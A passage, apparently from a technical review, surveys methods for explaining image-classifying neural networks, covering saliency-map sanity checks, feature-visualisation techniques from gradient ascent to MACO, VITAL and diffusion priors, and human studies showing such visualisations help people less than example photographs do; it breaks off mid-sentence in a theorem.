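Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this suspicion in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. They made this replacement in Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages. After each stage they compared the new map with the original, mainly by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

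The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarse map that adds up the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by how much each affects the class score. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same throughout. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from X-rays of bones, the guided backpropagation map was practically identical to the map from the same network with random weights.

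In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's shape.

Some methods produce maps that look similar even after their values have changed. One of these multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the method's map of a bird still looked like a bird because the pixel values themselves showed one. With the signs of the values included, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero.

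They found the failing maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A network with a single 3 × 3 filter helps to explain why. If the network sums all its ReLU outputs, the derivative for a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area of the image, these are either all on or all off, so the derivative is constant there and changes only near an edge. This applies to the plain gradient too, so a method that passes the test may still draw edges just because the network is convolutional.

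Guided backpropagation probably depends on the model to some extent, although Adebayo and colleagues describe it as independent of the model. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, a random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the trained network removed much of the background. When they loaded the trained weights from the bottom up, each additional group of convolutional layers removed more of the image. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers, which produce the class scores, made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore shows what the convolutional filters let through, but very little about how the network chooses a class.

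### The reply, and how researchers use the test now

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could make the maps for a random and a trained network look similar. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The map for a random network may well highlight it, and the map for a trained network should, so similar maps do not necessarily mean that the method is insensitive to the network. They argued that the same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object.

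They therefore designed tasks where the correct map had to differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In another, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a fixed group of five classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. In both tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object in the trained networks, while their maps for random networks highlighted both. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that both methods pass the test, and that it may be too weak to choose between them.

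Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, and it doesn't answer the main complaint. They never compared one network's maps for two different classes in the same image, which is where Nie and colleagues found guided backpropagation insensitive. The espresso result also fits the idea of partial image recovery, since a network trained to ignore baboons may learn filters that stop responding to them. The experiments do show that guided backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned to ignore. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test, that a map which doesn't depend on the network cannot explain the network.

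The original verdict is still the common one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model or its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists guided backpropagation as failing both tests and the plain gradient as passing both, and warns that the outcome depends on the implementation, the network and the data set. It also cites Adebayo and colleagues for the deconvnet failing, but they did not test the deconvnet. The stronger evidence against the deconvnet comes from Nie and colleagues.

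Researchers still use the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity after randomisation as evidence that the maps of a newer type of image network show what the model uses. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, but treats the result as one diagnostic among others and cites criticism of randomising from the top down.

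A method that passes the test on one network may fail it on another. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a network that recognises crop diseases in photographs, using 40 images of apple plants. It includes SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image and which Adebayo and colleagues had found sensitive to shuffled labels. After the classifier, the part of the network that names the disease, was randomised, SmoothGrad's map still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. The correlation was 0.81 when the last block of layers was randomised as well, and it dropped to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were included. For Grad-CAM, randomising the classifier alone lowered the correlation to 0.39. So even a method built on the plain gradient can produce much the same map after the classifier has lost everything it learned.

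## Why did early preferred images look like noise, and what made them readable?

When activation maximisation starts from noise instead of a photograph, with no constraint to keep the image realistic, it usually produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit very strongly. Researchers have found many constraints that prevent this, but a stronger constraint makes it harder to tell which parts of the image come from the unit rather than the constraint.

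### Strong responses to meaningless images

A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every way of choosing them gives static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of this space. The network is trained only on photographs, so training does little to control how a unit responds to other images. Gradient ascent changes the image to increase the unit's response, even if the result looks nothing like a photograph.

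Images very close to photographs can also produce such strong responses. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. They suggested that these images are so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, but are spread so densely that one lies near virtually every test image.

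Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the networks' linear nature. For example, in a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values where every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the sum by about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel. If each pixel instead moves in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. This is the most effective change, and it looks like noise unless the signs of the weights happen to form a shape. Gradient ascent repeatedly makes the same kind of change.

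A search that doesn't use derivatives can also find unrecognisable images, so the derivatives are not the only cause of the problem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a changed image if the network gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. For every digit, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that a handwritten-digit network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence.

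An ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of evolution, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved small formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which gives regular, repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence for these images was 88.11%, about as high as for photographs. People could not have named the class from these images, but they could often see a connection once they knew it. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

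Removing some of the repeated elements from a fooling image often lowered the network's confidence a little. The network was evidently adding up evidence from each copy regardless of whether the arrangement made sense, which helps to explain the ostrich heads without bodies in early class images. Some fooling images also fooled a second network with different starting weights or a different design, while others fooled only the first. Even after many rounds of adding fooling images to the digit network's training data as a separate class and retraining it, new searches still found images that fooled it.

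### Checkerboards in the gradient

Part of the noise comes from the way networks skip positions. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If every weight is 1 and every output counts equally, the derivatives for pixels 2 to 6 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. Each step of gradient ascent adds this alternating pattern to the image, whatever the unit responds to.

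In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues name strided convolutions and pooling as an important cause of the fine patterns, though they say nobody fully understands these patterns. Adjusting the step size did not remove the noise. Longer searches tended to reveal some of what the unit detects, but noise still dominated the image.

### Penalties on fine detail

The first remedies acted directly on the pixels. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues applied a small correction *r* to the image after every step:

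$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here *a* is the unit's response and η is the step size. One choice of *r* is L2 decay, which multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1. This has the same effect as the L2 penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, because that penalty's derivative is proportional to the pixel value. A second choice sets small pixel values to zero, so that only the regions that matter most to the unit remain.

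The third choice is blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, an alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes zero except at its ends, while a row of equal values stays the same. An edge 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, ¼, ¾, 1, so blurring weakens real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by averaging only neighbours of similar colour.

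Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation. In its simplest form it is

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2$$

The total variation penalty is 5 for the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which has five jumps, and 1 for the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has one. The L2 penalty is 3 for both. But the total variation penalty is only 0.2 for the gradual ramp 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, so it also penalises sharp edges more than soft ones.

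They used it to find out how much of a photograph survives in a given layer. The layer's code, Φ(*x*<sub>0</sub>), is the full list of its outputs for a photograph *x*<sub>0</sub>. The search looks for another image with nearly the same code:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_x \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

If the reconstruction has the right objects in slightly wrong places, the layer has probably discarded exact positions. But when a layer discards information, many images share the same code, and the penalty *R* determines which of them the search returns. A smooth patch in the reconstruction may therefore mean that the layer lost the texture there, or only that the total variation penalty favours smooth patches.

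### Moving the image between steps

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. In the example with the three-pixel filter, shifting the image by one pixel on half the steps gives every pixel a derivative of 1 on some steps and 2 on others. The derivative averages 1.5 at every pixel, so the checkerboard disappears. A shape that excites the unit at any position remains despite the shifts.

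Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka used jitter in DeepDream, the work that made these pictures famous. DeepDream, which they presented on Google's research blog in 2015, maximises the sum of the squares of all responses in a layer. The derivative of *a*² is 2*a* times the derivative of *a*, so a response of 10 gets ten times the weight of a response of 1, and the search strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. When they started from a photograph of clouds, animals appeared in the sky. ImageNet has many categories of dogs and cats, so a network trained on it has many units that respond to parts of animals. The pictures show what a layer responds to in a photograph, but not what any one unit responds to.

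Olah and colleagues extended jitter to other transformations. They looked for an image that excites the unit on average over random changes τ:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

At each of 2,560 steps, Feature Visualization (Olah et al., 2017) padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to 8 more pixels and cropped the padding. These transformations remove noise that depends on exact pixel positions. They may also make a unit that depends on exact position or angle look less specific than it is.

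### Searching among waves

Olah and colleagues also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, the number of cycles it completes across the image. They adjusted the strengths of these waves, *z*, instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here 𝓕<sup>−1</sup> adds the waves up into an image, and *w* multiplies each wave by a number that falls as its frequency *f* rises. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/*f*, so let *w* = 1/*f*. The derivative with respect to *z* then contains one factor of *w*, and turning *z* back into an image multiplies by *w* again. If the derivative with respect to the image is the same for both waves, a plain gradient step therefore changes a wave with 100 cycles 10,000 times less than a wave with one cycle. Olah and colleagues also transformed the colours, because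 the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

Unlike blur, this method doesn't rule out any pattern, so a fine pattern can still form if the derivative keeps pointing towards it, only more slowly. In principle, the best image stays the same and only the route to it changes. Olah and colleagues could not say whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different peak. An ordinary search kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is just slow. But even with no other constraints, the new method still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

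### Several pictures for one unit

To show the different kinds of thing that one unit may respond to, Olah and colleagues made several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them:

$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

*G<sub>a</sub>* is a table recording how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds in the same places in image *a*, so *C* is low when all the images have similar textures. For one GoogLeNet channel, a single generated image showed the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it strongly were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Including *C* can also create differences unrelated to the channel, such as extra eyes.

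Nguyen and colleagues looked for the variety in photographs instead. The method they used for "bell pepper", which starts each search from an average of similar photographs, also works for hidden units. For each unit, they took the 1,000 images that activated it most, out of 50,000 validation images, and grouped them by similarity. They found that units in higher layers respond to more varied images than units in lower layers. They also reduced the repeated fragments by first making a blurry object in the centre and then refining the central pixels more than the edges.

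The colours and layout of the average photograph influence the search. A background common to all the averaged photographs may remain in the final picture even if the unit doesn't respond to it. The constraints can also keep the search from reaching the strongest response. This probably explains why the network's top label for some pictures made for "grocery store" was "custard apple". Nguyen and colleagues were sure that without regularisation the search would have made "grocery store" the top label.

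### A second network that makes the images

In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues restricted the search much more tightly. They used a generator *G*, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image, and searched over *z* instead of the pixels:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z)) - \lambda \|z\|^2$$

Backpropagation runs from the unit through the network under study and then through the generator. Both networks' weights stay fixed during the search. Because the generator was trained on photographs, nearly everything it produces looks like a photograph.

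Nguyen, Clune and colleagues made the results more varied in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Each step of their search moves *z* towards values that are common for real images, raises the probability of the chosen class, and adds random noise, which stops the search from settling on one picture. Maximising the class probability makes better sense here than in an unconstrained search, because the probability of an image *x* within class *c* is proportional to *p*(*x*)*P<sub>c</sub>*(*x*). Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image and *P<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the network's probability for class *c*.

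These pictures were the most realistic of their time, but Olah and colleagues pointed out that it may be unclear which parts come from the generator. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. Photographs rarely show fur without an animal, so a generator trained on them will probably draw a dog, and a reader will take the unit for a dog detector. *Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from unconstrained search, which finds adversarial patterns, to picking photographs from a data set. In those photographs, what makes a unit respond appears together with whatever tends to accompany it.

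### Larger networks and MACO

The noise returned when researchers studied newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues fails on large ResNets and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Adding more transformations did not help. They used a vision transformer to make 10 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and these images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The older VGG networks did not have this problem.

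Their method, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude, which is its strength, from its phase, which is the position of its crests. It fixes the magnitudes *r* at their average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Experiments on human vision had found that people recognise objects mainly by the phase of the waves that make up an image. Fel and colleagues fix the strength of every wave and change only the phase, which stops fine noise from building up. Their search takes 256 steps and keeps only two transformations, random crops and added noise. They also average the derivatives over the search to find where the image changed most, and make the rest transparent.

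They compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 class images for each of three networks. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a separate network's activations to compare two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. MACO's images were modestly closer to real photographs, with an FID of 231 against 250 on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, and 313 against 318 on a ResNet. Six other classifiers were also given the images, and they named the right class for 82% to 97% of the MACO images made from the ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. In a test with people, MACO's images helped them predict a network's responses and the Fourier images did not.

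Fel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one after another to see what each contributed. These are the results for FlexiViT, where a lower "distance to class" means that an image is closer to real photographs of its class:

| Version | Distance to class | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
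| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |

Each transformation made the images look more like photographs but lowered the class score. The full method reaches less than half the score of the same search without transformations, so its image is not literally the network's preferred one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image may not explain the network well. They add that if a network relies on misleading cues, its images may have to depart from the frequencies found in natural photographs, and their own measures would then give those images worse scores.

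How well MACO works also depends heavily on what it maximises. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, made MACO images for the six neurons that contributed most to a classification, then tested whether the images preserved the features behind it. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a vision transformer. They also replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. This raised the transformer's accuracy to 0.99 but lowered ResNet-50's to 0.83. The transformer's failure therefore came from the choice of neurons, not the image constraint.

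### Matching photographs instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in several layers have a similar spread to those of reference photographs. These references come either from a class or from the image patches most relevant to a hidden unit. The method matches activations by rank. Suppose a channel gives 5, 1 and 3 for the new image and 2, 0 and 4 for a photograph. Then 5 is matched with 4, 3 with 2, and 1 with 0. The search reduces the mean squared difference, which is 1 here. An image with thirty dog faces would produce too many high values, so this measure discourages repetition.

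ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of the Fourier method's. CLIP, a separate network trained on images with captions, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a user study also preferred VITAL's images.

MACO's 29.4% is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' results, in which six other networks recognised nearly all the images MACO made from a ResNet. The two teams used different ResNets, and Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues used MACO to make images 224 pixels wide. Figures for one method therefore depend heavily on its settings, and comparisons by the makers of a rival method need some caution.

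Görgün and colleagues object to generators because nobody can tell what the generator added. The same objection applies in part to their own method, VITAL, which takes its statistics from photographs that strongly activate the unit. If most of the photographs for a beak unit show grass, an image made to match them will tend to include grass. They address this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, computed by passing the unit's response back through the network. In their example, this removes background that doesn't affect the unit's response. But the result then depends on the relevance method, and methods of this kind have known failures.

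### Diffusion models and the hidden prior

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER*, by Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), searches for words that make one such model, Stable Diffusion, produce images that excite a chosen unit. *DEXTER* was tested on 30 ImageNet classes by generating 100 images per class and measuring how strongly they activated the class. It scored 75.4 on average, compared with 64.7 when Stable Diffusion was given only the name of the class.

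This comparison is the most informative one in the paper because the class name contains no information about the classifier. For the 15 classes where the classifier relies on the object itself, the search added almost nothing, scoring 87.9 against 86.4 for the name alone. For the 15 classes where it relies on incidental features such as the background, the search raised the score from 43.1 to 63.0, so those images did reveal something about the classifier.

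Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether the image model's tendencies distort the result. They started searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still recovered features of the right class. This shows that the starting word does little harm, but not that the classifier responds to every detail Stable Diffusion adds to the tiger.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the general difficulty in mathematical form. Maximising *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the most probable image under

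$$\pi(x) \propto \exp(a(x))\cdot\exp(-\lambda R(x))$$

The second factor is the prior, an assumption about which images are likely before considering the unit's response. Every regulariser implies one. The L2 penalty's prior treats each pixel as an independent random number centred on zero, so nearly all images drawn from it look like noise, though the most probable image is flat grey. Early preferred images contained both noise and large grey areas, roughly as one would expect from this prior.

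Zhou and colleagues propose to replace it with the distribution of natural images, *p*(*x*), and to draw samples instead of looking for the maximum:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp(\beta\,a(x))$$

Suppose 90% of images give a response of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 3. With β = 1, the three groups make up about 51%, 38% and 11% of the samples. With β = 3, they make up about 1%, 31% and 69%. A search for the maximum would show only the images with a response of 3, however rare they are. EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model for *p*(*x*) and shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the unit's response.

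One test compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, an earlier method that also searches for prompts, on 100 features of DINOv3, a large image network. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each method was tuned to reach similar activations, averaging 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second quality measure, EnergyDPS (6.78) and DiffExplainer (6.75) were almost equal, and MACO scored lower, at 4.49. Human raters also found the EnergyDPS images clearer.

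Another of their experiments shows that activation alone does little to determine the picture. They steered images increasingly strongly towards a fixed text description while keeping a feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the description, rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed substantially. Many different images can therefore excite a unit, and the method's prior largely determines which one a reader sees. EnergyDPS also has such a prior, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The unconstrained search finds those patterns most easily.

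## Do the images show correctly what a unit does?

If the prior largely determines what a synthesised image looks like, a clear image is weak evidence about the unit. For about a decade after Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, researchers judged the results mostly by eye. A stricter test is whether people who have seen the images can predict how the unit responds to photographs.

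There was good reason to expect synthesised images to pass such a test. Top images show both what makes a unit respond and whatever usually appears with it, such as beaks and blue sky alongside feathers, whereas gradient ascent should add only what raises the response. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". If so, synthesised images should help people more than photographs do.

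### Which of two photographs excites the channel more?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on GoogLeNet. For each channel, they ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by the average of the channel's activation map. Participants saw two photographs, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that excites the channel more. In two conditions, they also saw nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that produce very low responses. These were synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues in one condition and photographs in the other. A third condition had no reference images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

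Ten people who already knew about such networks did this for 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often confident. Without reference images their accuracy was close to chance. A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them without any expertise, on 80 channels. The gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthesised images and 91% for photographs, and expertise made no significant difference. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 64% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

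Kriegeskorte warned in 2015 that the units shown in publications might be exceptions. Nine of the 45 channels were therefore ones that the experimenters or Olah and colleagues had picked for being easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen ones, but they still did better with photographs than with synthesised images.

The synthesised images also excited the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the response matched that of the top photographs, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything. The recognisable patterns therefore appeared only when a channel responded far more strongly than it does to photographs, which is a reason to doubt that they show how the channel ordinarily behaves.

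Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the participants were also judging photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network responds to photographs, so the test should use them. This is a good reply, but the task has another weakness. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking and often showed very different things, such as a dish of food and a cat. A person who has just seen nine pictures of food can choose the food without knowing what about it excites the channel. The experiment shows that photographs are better for recognising similar photographs, but it doesn't test the claim about causes.

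### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and listeners raised this point, which led to a second study. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict how covering part of the image changes it. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the response most and the other where it lowered the response least. Participants had to say which copy excited the channel more. Both copies show the same scene, so a general resemblance to the reference images is of little help in choosing between them.

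The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen GoogLeNet channels, two from each of nine layers. In total, 323 crowd workers and two of the experimenters completed more than 12,000 trials. Each condition had 50 crowd workers, who saw only one type of reference image. The two experimenters took part in every condition to estimate the best performance one could expect.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experimenters |
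|---|---|---|
| Nine synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthesised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and none helped significantly more than another. People scored 60% without any reference images because they could guess that a channel responds to the main object. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch. Synthesised images therefore gave scores about seven percentage points higher than no reference images, and four points higher than these rules, which ignore the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues reported no evidence that synthesised images give people a better causal understanding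 than simple alternatives.

Accuracy varied widely between channels. People were nearly always right for a few channels, close to chance for many, and clearly below chance for one. They also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they excited the channel.

The test was rather coarse, as Zimmermann and colleagues partly acknowledge. The square covers about 16% of the image. Synthesised images are supposed to show whether a channel responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face, but a square that size over the face will often hide the eye too, so the correct answer may be the same for both kinds of channel. People who had learned this distinction from the images would then gain nothing from it in this task. The result counts strongly against the idea that synthesised images give people a better general understanding of what drives a channel, and less strongly against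 the idea that they show fine detail.

### Are larger and newer networks easier to understand?

Both studies used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Later networks have many more channels and learn from far more images, so each channel might have a clearer job. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the first task, the choice between two different photographs. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The set included a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, versions of both trained first on 400 million captioned images, and a "robust" ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input.

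The study drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks for careless answers.

With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. It did not improve with more weights or more training data, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet. Most of the differences between networks were not significant. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from scale, though the newest networks' lower accuracy makes this less likely.

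Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks where the experiment included them. It included none for the vision transformers, because the experimenters found no synthesis method they trusted. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the result, because for each unit a program searched for the setting that gave the most varied images while still exciting the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Synthesised images were clearly more helpful for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, probably because fewer meaningless patterns excite the units of a network that resists adversarial changes. But even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful.

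In a slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, participants compared photographs from the 99th percentile with their counterparts at the low end, instead of photographs from the very ends of the ranking. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and dropped close to chance when they were synthesised. It fell further when the photographs being compared came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy.

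A harder test could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and another just below them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the responses of 15 GoogLeNet units form a single peak that falls away smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. This makes a sudden change less likely but doesn't rule it out. Either way, people who could recognise a unit's most extreme photographs had learned little about how it responds to the rest, and a name based on top images is limited in the same way.

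Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people will have to design networks for interpretability instead of expecting larger networks to become interpretable on their own. They assumed that each unit carries its own meaning, so their conclusion applies to individual units. A larger network might still express its features more clearly in combinations of units.

### Results for newer images

All three studies used versions of the method from 2017, and better images might give better results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives details of the test in which MACO's images helped people and the older Fourier images did not. The 174 participants, recruited online, did the task with covered squares. Each saw images from one method, or no images, and judged units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both the method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly.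 The results from 2021 therefore don't hold for every method of making images. The test does not settle the comparison with photographs, because doing better than no images is a lower standard than doing better than photographs.

In Görgün and colleagues' user study, participants rated how well VITAL's images fit a given word, rated how well its images for hidden units match photographs that excite those units, and described images in their own words. VITAL also did best in a further test where people chose among options. In the hidden-unit ratings, though, an image can score well just by looking like the photographs. The ratings therefore show that the images are easier to recognise, but not whether people can learn anything from them that they couldn't learn from the photographs.

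### Do synthesised images pass through the network like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested synthesised images by examining activity inside the network, without human participants. If a synthesised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same channels as photographs of cats in the layers leading to the output.

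They used the class outputs of GoogLeNet, because people know what these should respond to. They fed an image made for each class through the network and recorded the activations in every layer. They then compared these with the activations for photographs, using Spearman rank correlation. Two reference values show how to read the result. One is the average correlation *r*<sub>same</sub> between photographs of the same class, and the other is the average correlation *r*<sub>diff</sub> between photographs of different classes. If *r*<sub>vis</sub> is the correlation between the synthesised image and photographs of its class, the normalised score is

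$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.2, and a synthesised cat and a cat photograph at 0.23, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means the synthesised image is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and a score of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

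The similarity score was around 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

A synthesised image that isolated the cause should score below 1 even if it were a perfect explanation, because it would leave out the backgrounds and lighting that photographs of the same class share. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, would be harmless. But neither point explains a score near 0 in middle layers that respond to parts of objects, because an image that contained the parts of a cat should look more like a cat than like an aeroplane there. The check covered one network, one method and only class outputs, so it can't show how well the images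 describe middle-layer channels.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. An auditor should therefore not rely on such images for a network that somebody else trained.

### What can a maximum reveal?

Better optimisation might fix the images, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search would not fully show what a unit does. Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's response to an image *x*, with the response and every pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose the search finds the images *x*<sub>max</sub> and *x*<sub>min</sub> that give the highest and lowest possible responses, *f*<sub>max</sub> and *f*<sub>min</sub>. A reader then uses the two images and their responses to make a prediction *f̂*(*x*) for every other image, by any rule.

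One rule needs no thought. If the reader always predicts the value halfway between *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>, the error is never more than half the range. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with the same two images and the same two responses for which

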